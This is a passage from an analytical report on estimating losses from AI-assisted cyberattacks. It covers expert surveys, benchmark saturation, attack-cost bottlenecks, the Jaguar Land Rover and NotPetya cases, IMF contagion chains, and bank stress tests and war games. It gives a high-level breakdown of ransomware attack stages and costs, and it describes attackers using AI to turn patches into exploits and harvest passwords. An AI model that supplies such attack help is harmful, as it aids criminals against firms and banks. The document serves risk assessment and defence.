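The study's benchmark scores come from 2025 and are now well out of date. Cybench scores were already rising quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than half later that year.

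A benchmark is saturated when models can reliably solve all its tasks. Its scores then no longer track further increases in risk, because the experts' estimates stop at the hardest task. Two models that both score 100% receive the same estimate, even if one is far more capable. OpenAI's Astra has already scored 100% on a different set of cyber tasks, ExploitBench, which therefore could not distinguish it from a stronger successor.

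The estimate for a saturated benchmark therefore best describes a model that has only just reached the top of the scale. It is also one of the least certain estimates, because the experts were judging abilities that no model had yet shown. To extend the scale, researchers would have to find a harder test and ask the experts about it. Replacing both benchmarks would require another 50 estimates from each expert per round. Murray and colleagues want to combine several tests for each quantity, but if they asked about every combination, the number of estimates would grow very quickly. Two tests with five levels each would require 25 estimates per quantity instead of five.

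### Measuring the cost of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start from the time and skill an attack requires. They argue that sophisticated attacks have been rare partly because some stages take so much of both. Finding an unknown flaw, for instance, can take an expert months. They think the main danger is that AI will make these stages quick and easy.

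Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven types of attack, which Murray and colleagues later used as a starting point for their own list. The next step is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for the attacker. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, describe the cut-off for a bottleneck as 10% of the total resources for the attack. Testers then measure how far a model reduces the cost of each bottleneck and combine the results into a single score.

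Suppose that an attack on the wholesaler costs a criminal group $50,000 in time and equipment. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Cost | Share of total | Bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw and write the exploit | $30,000 | 60% | Yes |
| Move through the network and find the backups | $15,000 | 30% | Yes |
| Rent servers | $3,000 | 6% | No |
| Write the ransom demand | $2,000 | 4% | No |

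A model that writes perfect ransom demands for free saves the group 4%, while one that does nothing except halve the work on the exploit saves 30%. A defender who saw these figures would worry much more about the second model.

To measure how much AI saves an attacker, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest comparing the model's speed with a person's, and recording its success rate, the skill its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on many targets. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that an outside company had written and kept private, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. It solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI was mainly making attackers faster and letting them work on a larger scale, and had not yet given them fundamentally new abilities.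 That conclusion was reasonable for a model from early 2025, but it can't be applied to models from late 2026. The researchers also found that most cyber tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect other stages of an attack where AI may help, such as researching targets and avoiding detection.

Cost is especially useful for estimating the number of attempts, on which Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed widely. If a model cuts the work on each attack from 40 hours to 10, a group with the same staff could make up to four times as many attempts. But the group might prefer to work less, or the lower cost might attract competitors. Converting a saving into an estimate of losses in dollars still requires predicting how criminals will respond, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. Murray and colleagues give more weight to the likelihood of each step, partly because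 they think it can be used for more kinds of risk than cost can.

### Narrow questions or a direct one

Researchers could skip these steps, give experts a full description of a new AI model, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Specialists disagree about whether this would produce better estimates than asking about each step and multiplying the answers.

Supporters of the direct question argue that experts should use everything they know. A Cybench score doesn't show that Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and took control of the computer, but an expert who reads the full test report can take that into account. Experts can also allow for reactions that simple multiplication leaves out. If ransomware becomes more profitable, more criminals will take it up. If losses rise quickly, firms will spend more on security and governments may intervene. Defenders can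 also use AI to find their own flaws, although publishing many fixes could expose firms that are slow to install them. Any of these reactions could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would.

Those who prefer narrow questions reply that a direct question requires experts to do the whole calculation in their heads. One expert might picture small firms and another a power grid, so their answers would differ even if they agreed on all the facts. Narrow questions make it easier to ensure that everyone is considering the same event, and the answers show where the risk comes from. A defender can't tell from a total of $162 million whether to spend money on backups or software updates, and an expert who thinks the total is too high can't identify which figure is wrong.

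Narrow questions that produce more agreement among experts can also hide disagreement about the total. Suppose two experts accept every figure behind the $162 million estimate, assuming that firms' defences stay as they are. One of them also believes that firms will improve their backups and halve the loss, so her own estimate is $81 million. The survey would still show perfect agreement, because the organisers assumed fixed defences and never asked about changes.

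Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model defenders' responses in detail, arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a weaker justification for estimates about models that don't exist yet. Researchers could add the missing responses to the calculation, but each one requires further estimates, and poor estimates could make the result less accurate. Experts also might not account for these responses even if a question allowed them to.

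Suppose that estimates of the four main quantities are each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the combined estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the combined estimate will be off by a factor of 16. Asking narrow questions is therefore better than guessing directly only if the direct guess would usually be further from the truth, and nobody has measured this for AI-assisted attacks.

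Researchers can also use each method to check the other. After asking an expert for 50 narrow estimates, a researcher could add five questions about total damage, one for each level of difficulty. A large gap between the expert's direct answer and the total from multiplying the narrow estimates would suggest that the scenario omits something the expert considers important, or that the expert has not thought through the steps.

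### Asking 272 experts directly

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and asked them direct questions in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the distribution of answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds.

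The study covered 24 areas of risk, and participants rated severity only for the areas they knew about. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. They did this both for a future with no new measures against AI risks and for one in which governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the areas.

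| Area of risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 areas had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the combined chance, because they didn't ask about it and the risks are probably correlated.

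The averages also don't show how strongly participants disagreed about the worst outcomes. An average of 21% could mean that everyone chose a number near 21%, or that a third chose 60% and the rest chose 1.5%. The participants may have been more worried than other specialists. Some volunteered through a public form, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

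The study partly supports the worry that people answering a broad question have different events in mind. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes biological and autonomous weapons as well as ransomware, so the 21% figure is not an estimate for cyberattacks alone. Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic measures only briefly and accept that participants may have imagined different policies. Participants could also have interpreted the financial threshold differently. Cybercrime may already cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so one participant could reach $100 billion by adding up AI's share of ordinary fraud and ransomware over five years, while another might count only a single disaster.

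## What counts as economic loss and how losses spread

People who agree on what happened in a cyberattack can still give very different figures for its cost, depending on which losses they count. Some may count only what the victim spent on repairs, while others add lost sales, suppliers' losses and the fall in the country's output. Anyone who sets a limit of, say, $100 billion in damage therefore has to state which losses it includes.

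### Kinds of loss

| Kind of loss | Example at the wholesaler | Does the whole economy lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom and theft | Money paid for the key to the files | Partly, because the criminals gain what the firm loses |
| Recovery cost | Technicians' wages and new servers | Yes, because the technicians could have done other useful work |
| Lost trade | Profit on orders it could not take | Partly, because some customers wait or buy from a rival |
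| Losses to suppliers and customers | A café runs out of stock and closes for a day | Partly, for the same reason |
| Defence spending | A better backup system | Yes, although it also prevents other losses |
| Lost output | Goods and services that nobody produces | Yes, but it overlaps with lost trade |

Economists call a ransom a transfer because the money changes hands rather than disappearing. It usually still counts as harm under safety rules, since few people would subtract the criminals' income from the victims' losses, and ransoms also fund further attacks.

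Losses from interrupted trade are easy to exaggerate. The right measure is a firm's lost sales minus the costs it avoids, because a wholesaler that sells nothing for three weeks also buys less stock. Adding the wholesaler's lost sales to its suppliers' lost sales counts the same goods twice.

Suppose $100,000 of the wholesaler's $300,000 loss is the cost of rebuilding and the other $200,000 is lost profit on missed orders. If rivals pick up half of those orders on similar terms, they gain $100,000, and the loss to the economy is $200,000. If several cafés also have to close and lose $60,000 between them, the loss to the economy rises to $260,000.

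### One attack, several totals

On 2 September 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) said it had suffered a cyberattack and was shutting down its systems worldwide. It made no cars for about five weeks and restarted its factories in stages from 8 October. Estimates of the cost range from about £250 million to £1.9 billion.

| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Analysts' estimate of £50 million a week, over five weeks | £250 million |
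| Costs that JLR attributed to the attack in its accounts, July to December 2025 | £260 million |
| Lost output of UK vehicle makers, September only | About £400 million |
| Fall in JLR's results compared with a year earlier, July to December 2025 | £1.7 billion |
| Losses to JLR and other organisations in the UK | £1.9 billion |

The weekly figure comes from a Reuters report cited in Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. The second row uses JLR (2025), which reported £196 million in attack-related costs for July to September, and JLR (2026), which added £64 million in the next quarterly results. JLR lists these expenses separately, and they do not include lost profit on cars it failed to make or sell.

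The profit JLR lost because of the attack is part of the £1.7 billion. Before tax and exceptional items, JLR went from a profit of £398 million to a loss of £485 million in the first of those quarters, and from a profit of £523 million to a loss of £310 million in the second. JLR blamed American tariffs, weaker demand in China and the planned end of its old Jaguar models as well as the attack.

The largest total, £1.9 billion for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of major cyber incidents. The centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The costs include interrupted business at JLR and its suppliers, the response to the incident, and rebuilding computer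 systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Retail Systems reports that JLR bears more than half of the total, which excludes any ransom. The total also excludes losses at JLR's factories, suppliers and dealers abroad, according to Reeves (2025), in *Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9bn in 'most economically damaging cyber event'*.

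The centre published its estimate in October, when it thought full production might not return until January 2026, based on JLR's restart after the first Covid lockdown. JLR was back to normal by mid-November, so the true cost may be lower than estimated.

The size of the loss also depends on how many sales were delayed and how many JLR lost for good. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’* reports that JLR could run at 120% of its previous capacity for three months. Thirteen weeks at that rate would replace 2.6 weeks of production, about half of a five-week stoppage. JLR returned to profit in the first three months of 2026, but JLR (2026) reported a loss after tax of £244 million for the full financial year, compared with a profit of £1.8 billion the year before.

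The UK's Office for National Statistics found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off the country's output that month. In an economy that produces roughly £3 trillion a year, this is about £400 million. The figure covers all UK vehicle makers, including one that was restructuring a plant, but excludes suppliers in other industries and losses in October. British dealers had their best September for new car registrations since 2020. Some people who would have bought a JLR car may have bought another make, so competitors may have gained part of what JLR lost.

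### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

JLR's losses spread through its supply chain. In two earlier events that analysts often use for comparison, the damage spread through software.

In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it reached companies around the world within hours. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, but the White House did not publish its method. Three of the largest victims, the drug company Merck and the transport companies FedEx and Maersk, estimated their own combined losses at about $1.6 billion, so most of the $10 billion is much harder to check.

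In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused an accidental outage when it sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, which insures companies against technology outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this. The estimate omits small businesses and companies outside the United States, so it isn't directly comparable to the NotPetya figure.

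### What cybercrime costs in a year

Published estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 of these estimates and gives a new one of about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Component | Evidence | Estimate per year |
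|---|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | A US academic survey, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Money that businesses lose, and their response costs | A UK government survey, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Defence | Figures for global spending on cybersecurity | $100 billion |

The researchers give several reasons to distrust higher figures. Many of these figures come from companies that sell security products and gain from alarming their customers. Others depend on questionable methods, or on economic models with many assumptions. Large surveys collect reports directly from victims, including people who never went to the police.

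Scaling a British survey up to the world also multiplies any error about thirtyfold, because the UK has roughly 3% of the world's economy. It assumes that countries with very different banks, computers and criminals lose money in proportion to the size of their economies. Cyber losses also probably have a heavy tail, so a survey can easily miss the few enormous ones.

The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security. Its categories also have no obvious place for suppliers' lost orders, which were a large part of the cost of the JLR attack. But much of the $200 billion that individuals lose is a transfer to criminals. An estimate of how much poorer cybercrime makes the world would have to add the missing costs and subtract the transfers.

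Even as a rough figure, $500 billion is useful for judging thresholds. If AI increased cybercrime losses by 20%, it would add $100 billion a year, enough to cross the damage thresholds that some AI companies use. But if the true baseline is $100 billion, AI would have to double losses to add as much, and if the baseline is $1 trillion, a 10% increase would be enough.

### Why many small losses escape the rules

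The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre considers the most costly in British history, cost the equivalent of about $2.5 billion. That is about 0.5% of GovAI's estimate for one year of cybercrime, so most of the total probably comes from far smaller crimes. An extra $100 billion in losses could come from 200 million frauds of $500 each.

AI companies' safety policies typically concern single events that cause large-scale damage. A model that helped criminals commit those 200 million frauds might never contribute to such an event, so a company applying its policy literally would have nothing to report. Each victim would see only a small crime, and each police force would see only a modest increase in fraud.

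Companies have some good reasons to concentrate on single events. A sudden catastrophe can overwhelm hospitals, banks or governments, whereas banks and police forces already deal with fraud and can adapt as it grows. A gradual rise should also leave time to respond, but only if someone notices it. The GovAI researchers conclude that existing data are too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI, because victims under-report, definitions of crime change, and no single source covers all the damage. Police and insurance records might reveal a tripling of losses, but probably not a rise of 20%.

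The law may be less restrictive than the companies' own policies. The European code of practice lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk, and the researchers think this could include AI that lets criminals carry out many more small attacks. But "sophisticated" doesn't fit a $500 fraud well, so a company could reasonably argue that the code does not apply.

### From one flaw to a financial shock

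Losses can also become very large if they all happen in the same week. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined this danger in May 2026 in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*. Its main concern is correlated failure, in which many institutions fail together because they depend on the same technology. In a longer IMF staff paper published that June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI endangers banks more by speeding up familiar attacks and spreading them across more targets than by creating new kinds of attack.

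According to the IMF, a software flaw can lead to a financial crisis mainly through payment disruptions, lost confidence, shortages of cash and forced sales. The following example uses invented figures to show one possible sequence.

1. **A shared weakness.** Hundreds of banks use the same software or rent computers from the same cloud company. Attackers use an AI model to find a flaw in it and write the exploit.
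2. **Simultaneous outages.** The attackers hit many banks before a fix is available. Other banks disconnect their own systems as a precaution.
3. **Halted payments.** A healthy bank begins the day with $1 billion in cash, expects to receive $5 billion from other banks and has to pay out $5.5 billion. The incoming payments don't arrive, so it is $4.5 billion short, although nobody has attacked it.
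4. **Withdrawals.** Customers and lenders cannot tell whether a bank that fails to pay has a computer problem or has run out of money. Those who can move their money elsewhere do so.
5. **Forced sales.** The bank sells bonds quickly to raise cash, which pushes down their price by 3%. Twenty other banks each hold $10 billion of the same bonds and value them at market prices, so they lose $6 billion between them. Some of them now look weak too, and their customers begin to withdraw money.

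If every bank runs its own copy of a flawed program, attackers have to break into each bank separately, and each bank has to install the fix. If the banks all depend on one cloud company, one break-in can stop them all, and one repair can restore them. Geo News' *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026) reports the IMF's warning that dependence on a few platforms and cloud providers is likely to increase the impact of any single flaw.

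The chain can break at several points. A central bank can lend the healthy bank $4.5 billion overnight, which removes its reason to sell bonds. If the outage lasts only a few hours, most customers may never consider withdrawing money, and the outage may stop the rest from doing so. Adrian and colleagues cite failures of the Bank of England's main payment system in 2023 and of the European Central Bank's in 2025 as evidence that technical problems can disrupt core markets. Neither failure led to a banking crisis. This is reassuring about short technical failures but less so about attacks, because an attacker could wait for a day when markets are already under strain or attack again after each repair. A central bank would also find it harder to lend if its own payment system were the target.

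According to the IMF, two conditions reduced the danger in May 2026: few people had access to the most capable AI models, and the specialised software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. Neither the May analysis nor the staff paper estimates how likely the whole chain is, so they support the claim that such a crisis could happen but not any particular probability.

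### Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled the economic loss from an attack on a major payments system that disrupts businesses around the world. They measured the loss as the reduction in global output over five years, at three levels of severity.

| Severity | Loss over five years | Probability | Described as |
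|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

The $9 trillion is an inference from the other figures. The well-known $3.5 trillion figure is the average loss across the three modelled attacks, weighted by their probabilities. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* gives the probability as roughly 3.3%, but that is the probability of the mildest attack, with a loss of $2.2 trillion. The probability of any of the three is 3.94%, and multiplying that by $3.5 trillion gives the $140 billion expected loss that Lloyd's reports.

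The probabilities are also ambiguous. Lloyd's states that they apply to the next five years, but a 1-in-30-year event has a 3.3% chance of happening in any one year and about a 16% chance over five. If the 3.32% covers five years, the major attack is closer to a 1-in-150-year event. The expected loss is $28 billion a year if the percentages cover five years and $140 billion a year if they are annual.

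On either reading, this is well below GovAI's central estimate of $500 billion a year for ordinary cybercrime. Over five years, that would come to about $2.5 trillion, more than the major version of the Lloyd's scenario. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lloyd's measures lost output while GovAI counts stolen money and defence spending. The totals are also a poor guide to how well people could cope. Millions of households and firms absorb the $2.5 trillion gradually, whereas a payments system failure could leave many of them unable to pay wages or buy food in the same week.

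More than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums go through Lloyd's market, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it still presents the attack as improbable. The Record notes that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. Both assessments date from 2023 or earlier, before AI models could find and exploit flaws in widely used software on their own.

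### Who finds the flaw first

AI could make simultaneous losses more likely because it makes flaws in common software easier to find and lets a small group attack many organisations before they install a fix. Adrian and colleagues report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply in recent years. They also cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, 65% less than a year earlier. Both trends leave defenders with less time, though faster break-ins are not all due to AI. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in its finding, since it sells protection against such intruders.

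But defenders often get the most capable models first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. It gave technology and financial companies access through Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in their own systems. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of serious unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Shared software helps defenders here, because the maintainers can write one fix for everybody. AI can also catch mistakes before a program is released, before attackers can use them.

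Finding most flaws first may not be enough to protect defenders, though. Suppose that people normally discover 20 serious flaws a year in a widely used program, and attackers find four of them first. With AI, people discover 100, and defenders find 90 of them first. The defenders' share has risen from 80% to 90%, but attackers now have ten flaws to use that defenders don't know about, instead of four.

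This disadvantage could be temporary. If a program contains 300 serious flaws and its maintainers fix 100 a year without adding new ones, they will have fixed them all in three years, and attackers will be worse off than before AI. But if programmers use AI to write much more code and check it carelessly, maintainers may never fix all the flaws. The GovAI researchers think AI could reduce cybercrime overall, but that nobody yet has the data to confirm it.

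The IMF argues that attackers still have the advantage because they can find and exploit a flaw faster than defenders can repair it. Adrian and colleagues expect this advantage to be greatest in poorer countries, where banks have fewer security staff and depend more on small software suppliers that are slow to issue fixes. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. For the next few years, the case that AI makes simultaneous losses more likely is therefore stronger for software that thousands of organisations have to update themselves than for a cloud service whose owner can repair it for every customer in an afternoon.

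Automatic updates would close much of this gap, but they can also send a mistake to millions of computers within minutes. The CrowdStrike outage began with such an update. Releasing each update to a small group of customers first would catch many mistakes, but it would leave everyone else exposed for longer. Adrian and colleagues place more emphasis on limiting the damage after a break-in, for example by dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Such barriers are expensive, but they work even when attackers find a flaw before defenders do.

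## Exercises, stress tests and simulations

An estimate that multiplies fixed inputs leaves out how criminals, firms and governments react to the losses. Regulators and researchers study these reactions by asking people to act out a scenario or by simulating people on a computer.

### How reactions change an estimate

In the invented example of ransomware attacks on small firms, 120 criminal groups with AI succeeded in 7.2% of their attempts, causing an expected loss of $162 million a year. The table continues the example for two rounds, as the firms react to the losses and then the criminals react to the firms.

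| | Most firms act | Few firms act |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | $162 million | $162 million |
| What the firms do | All of them improve their backups, which halves the success rate to 3.6% | A quarter of them improve their backups, which lowers the average success rate to 6.3% |
| Loss after the firms react | $81 million | $142 million |
| What the criminals do | A third of the groups give up, which leaves 80 | Groups learn to recognise unprepared firms and attack only those, and the profits attract another 120 groups |
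| Loss after the criminals react | $54 million | $324 million |

The same estimate leads to a loss of $54 million in one case and $324 million in the other. When few firms act, those with better backups are safer, but the criminals attack other firms instead. If the government then banned ransom payments and half the criminal groups gave up, the loss would fall back to $162 million. It might not fall that far, because victims who cannot buy a decryption key may take longer to recover.

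Attackers and banks already react to each other quickly. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), which draws on the law firm's experience of recent incidents, attackers use AI to turn a newly published security fix into a working exploit within hours. Once inside a network, their AI agents collect passwords and try them on many systems at once. The victim has to change the passwords faster than the agents can use them, which may mean shutting down services that customers rely on.

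LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026) cites International Monetary Fund figures that also show defenders have less time to respond. In more than 70% of cases in 2026, attackers exploited a flaw before or on the day it was disclosed, up from about 50% in 2025 and 20% in 2018. Much of the rise therefore came before the most capable AI models.

Banks cannot install a fix before it exists, so some regulators have changed their advice. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October 2026 that banks can no longer assume they will keep attackers out. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that she wants banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a separate system that can take over core services if attackers cripple the main one.

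In July 2026, the Bank of England found it unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

### Four ways to run a scenario

| Method | What happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Managers or officials hear about an unfolding attack and say what they would do | Whether people know who decides what, and where their plans conflict |
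| Stress test | Institutions show how they would cope with a specified severe shock | Whether each one could withstand that shock |
| War game | Opposing teams make moves and respond to each other | How an intelligent opponent might react to a plan |
| Agent-based model | A computer follows many simulated firms, banks or criminals, each with its own rules of behaviour | How trouble spreads and feeds on itself if those rules are right |

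At the wholesaler with forty employees, a tabletop exercise might reveal that only the outside contractor may disconnect the servers, and that nobody has his home number. In a stress test, the firm would have to restore all its files from backups within two days. In a war game, a team playing the criminals might learn that the firm has good backups and threaten to publish the customer records instead. An agent-based model could simulate thousands of wholesalers and show which ones criminals target when others improve their security.

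None of these methods estimates the probability of an attack, because each assumes that one happens. They also don't test a bank's actual defences, as the British programme CBEST does. According to the Bank of England, CBEST testers imitate real attacks on a firm to see whether it can block, detect and respond to them. This can reveal that a defence fails when everyone at a tabletop exercise believes it works, but CBEST usually covers one firm at a time and cannot show what happens when several banks are in trouble together.

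### The G7 exercises

G7 finance ministers agreed in Bangkok in October 2026 to hold tabletop exercises on the most capable AI models. According to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*, finance ministries and central banks will test how they would respond to AI-driven attacks and use the results to revise their manuals. They may invite private banks, depending on the scenario.

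LB.ua, relaying a Financial Times report, mentions two possible scenarios, one in which attackers use AI to strengthen a cyberattack and another in which they attack the infrastructure that AI depends on. A person familiar with the talks compared the exercise to a flight simulator, in which pilots practise for emergencies. The comparison is a little generous, because engineers can check a flight simulator against real aircraft, but no country has had an AI-driven attack on its whole banking system against which to check the exercise. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, points out that the scenarios closely resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years.

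An exercise of this kind is most useful for finding gaps in authority. Suppose attackers have stopped payments at banks in four countries, and it is six in the morning in London. Markets in Tokyo are open and officials in Washington are asleep. Someone has to decide whether to suspend trading, whom to tell and whether to name the bank where the attack began. A probability model can estimate the cost of an hour's delay, but officials have to work through the scenario to discover that two of them each expect the other to decide.

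Twenty-three financial authorities took part in a 2024 G7 exercise that assumed a large cyberattack on financial institutions in every G7 country, according to the British government's announcement, *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector*. The group completed another exercise in May 2026. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reported that it tested improvements that came out of earlier exercises, and that the G7 would now hold them more often.

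The Treasury announced the design of the May exercise but no detailed findings, and no results from the frontier AI exercises had appeared in the press by late November 2026. Secrecy makes some sense, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but outsiders cannot verify the improvements without the results.

### How banks coped in two stress tests

The Bank of England's *Stress testing* describes stress tests as a way to make sure that banks, insurers and other parts of the financial system can withstand severe scenarios. Most such tests are financial, such as checking whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a recession. Cyber stress tests check whether a bank could keep operating through a cyber incident and how quickly it could recover.

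In 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB) tested 109 banks with a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. The ECB chose 28 of them for a harder version, in which they had to restore their systems in practice and prove that they had succeeded. Supervisors also visited these 28 banks.

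The ECB (2024) concluded from its cyber security test that banks had response and recovery plans but still needed to improve. The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reports that the ECB told banks to work on keeping their business running after an attack, strengthen their backups and look more closely at outside providers. The results did not affect how much capital the ECB expects banks to hold.

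The evidence is much better for the 28 banks than for the other 81, because the 28 showed that they could restore a database at least once, while the others only submitted recovery plans. Even the practical test took place at a time that suited the ECB and the banks, and nobody was trying to stop the recovery. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* notes that Denmark's financial regulator, after a test of its own, advised banks to make cautious assumptions about recovery times.

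The Bank of England's 2024 test focused more on how banks affect each other. It was voluntary, and the scenario was an attack on the data used in settlement, the stage at which money and securities change hands after a trade. Participants worked through three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. They supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. Some acted as providers of the disrupted service and others as its customers.

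Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, report that the participants were good at modelling scenarios and had well-developed recovery plans. The problems came from decisions that made sense for one bank but could harm the rest:

- **Stopping all payments.** Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption. They thought that processing a few would make the records harder to sort out later, or that rules on treating customers fairly forbade them to put urgent payments first.
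- **Disconnecting.** A bank that cuts its connection to a shared system helps to contain the attack. It also prevents workarounds, such as processing the most important payments by hand, because these need a connection.
- **Reconnecting.** Banks want independent assurance that a system is safe before they reconnect to it. Participants accepted that this could take longer than the authorities' limit, under which banks should complete payments by the end of the day on which they are due.
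- **Lending.** Service providers could lend to customers who were waiting for money, but they did not know enough about their customers' needs to promise this in a long disruption.

The regulators could act on some of this immediately. The Financial Conduct Authority confirmed that prioritising payments that matter for financial stability was unlikely to break its fairness rules, and that processing payments strictly in the order they were submitted was more likely to do so. An earlier test of retail payments, in 2022, had led the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to revise its limit on disruption, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

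The Bank's 2026 test concerns the failure of a cloud company, and the Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. Banks experienced a smaller failure of this kind on 20 October 2026, when a power problem disrupted one of Google Cloud's three London zones for about eight hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, and that some Lloyds and HSBC customers also had trouble. The outage confirms that banks share a vulnerability to cloud failures, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a failure lasted a week or an attacker interfered with the repairs.

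Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test, and that in December 2026 the authorities will rehearse their response to several simultaneous AI incidents. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The head of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has also asked firms to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

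### War games about AI

Participants in most central-bank exercises respond to a scripted attack. In a war game, another team decides what the attackers do next, so a defence that works in the first round may fail in the second.

Intelligence Rising is a war game about competition to build advanced AI, in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that the organisers noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between the players often made the situation less stable. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but found them hard to maintain. Cybersecurity became important in many games, because a player that falls behind can try to steal a rival's technology.

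In the game, players steal AI models in reaction to losing, so the likelihood of theft depends on how the race is going. A scenario with a fixed number of threat actors would miss this. But the organisers wrote the rules that determine how fast technology advances and what players can do to each other, and players who agree to act out a race may compete harder than real officials would. So although the 43 games are good evidence that such a sequence is plausible, they are a poor guide to how often it would happen.

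### How one bank's caution spreads

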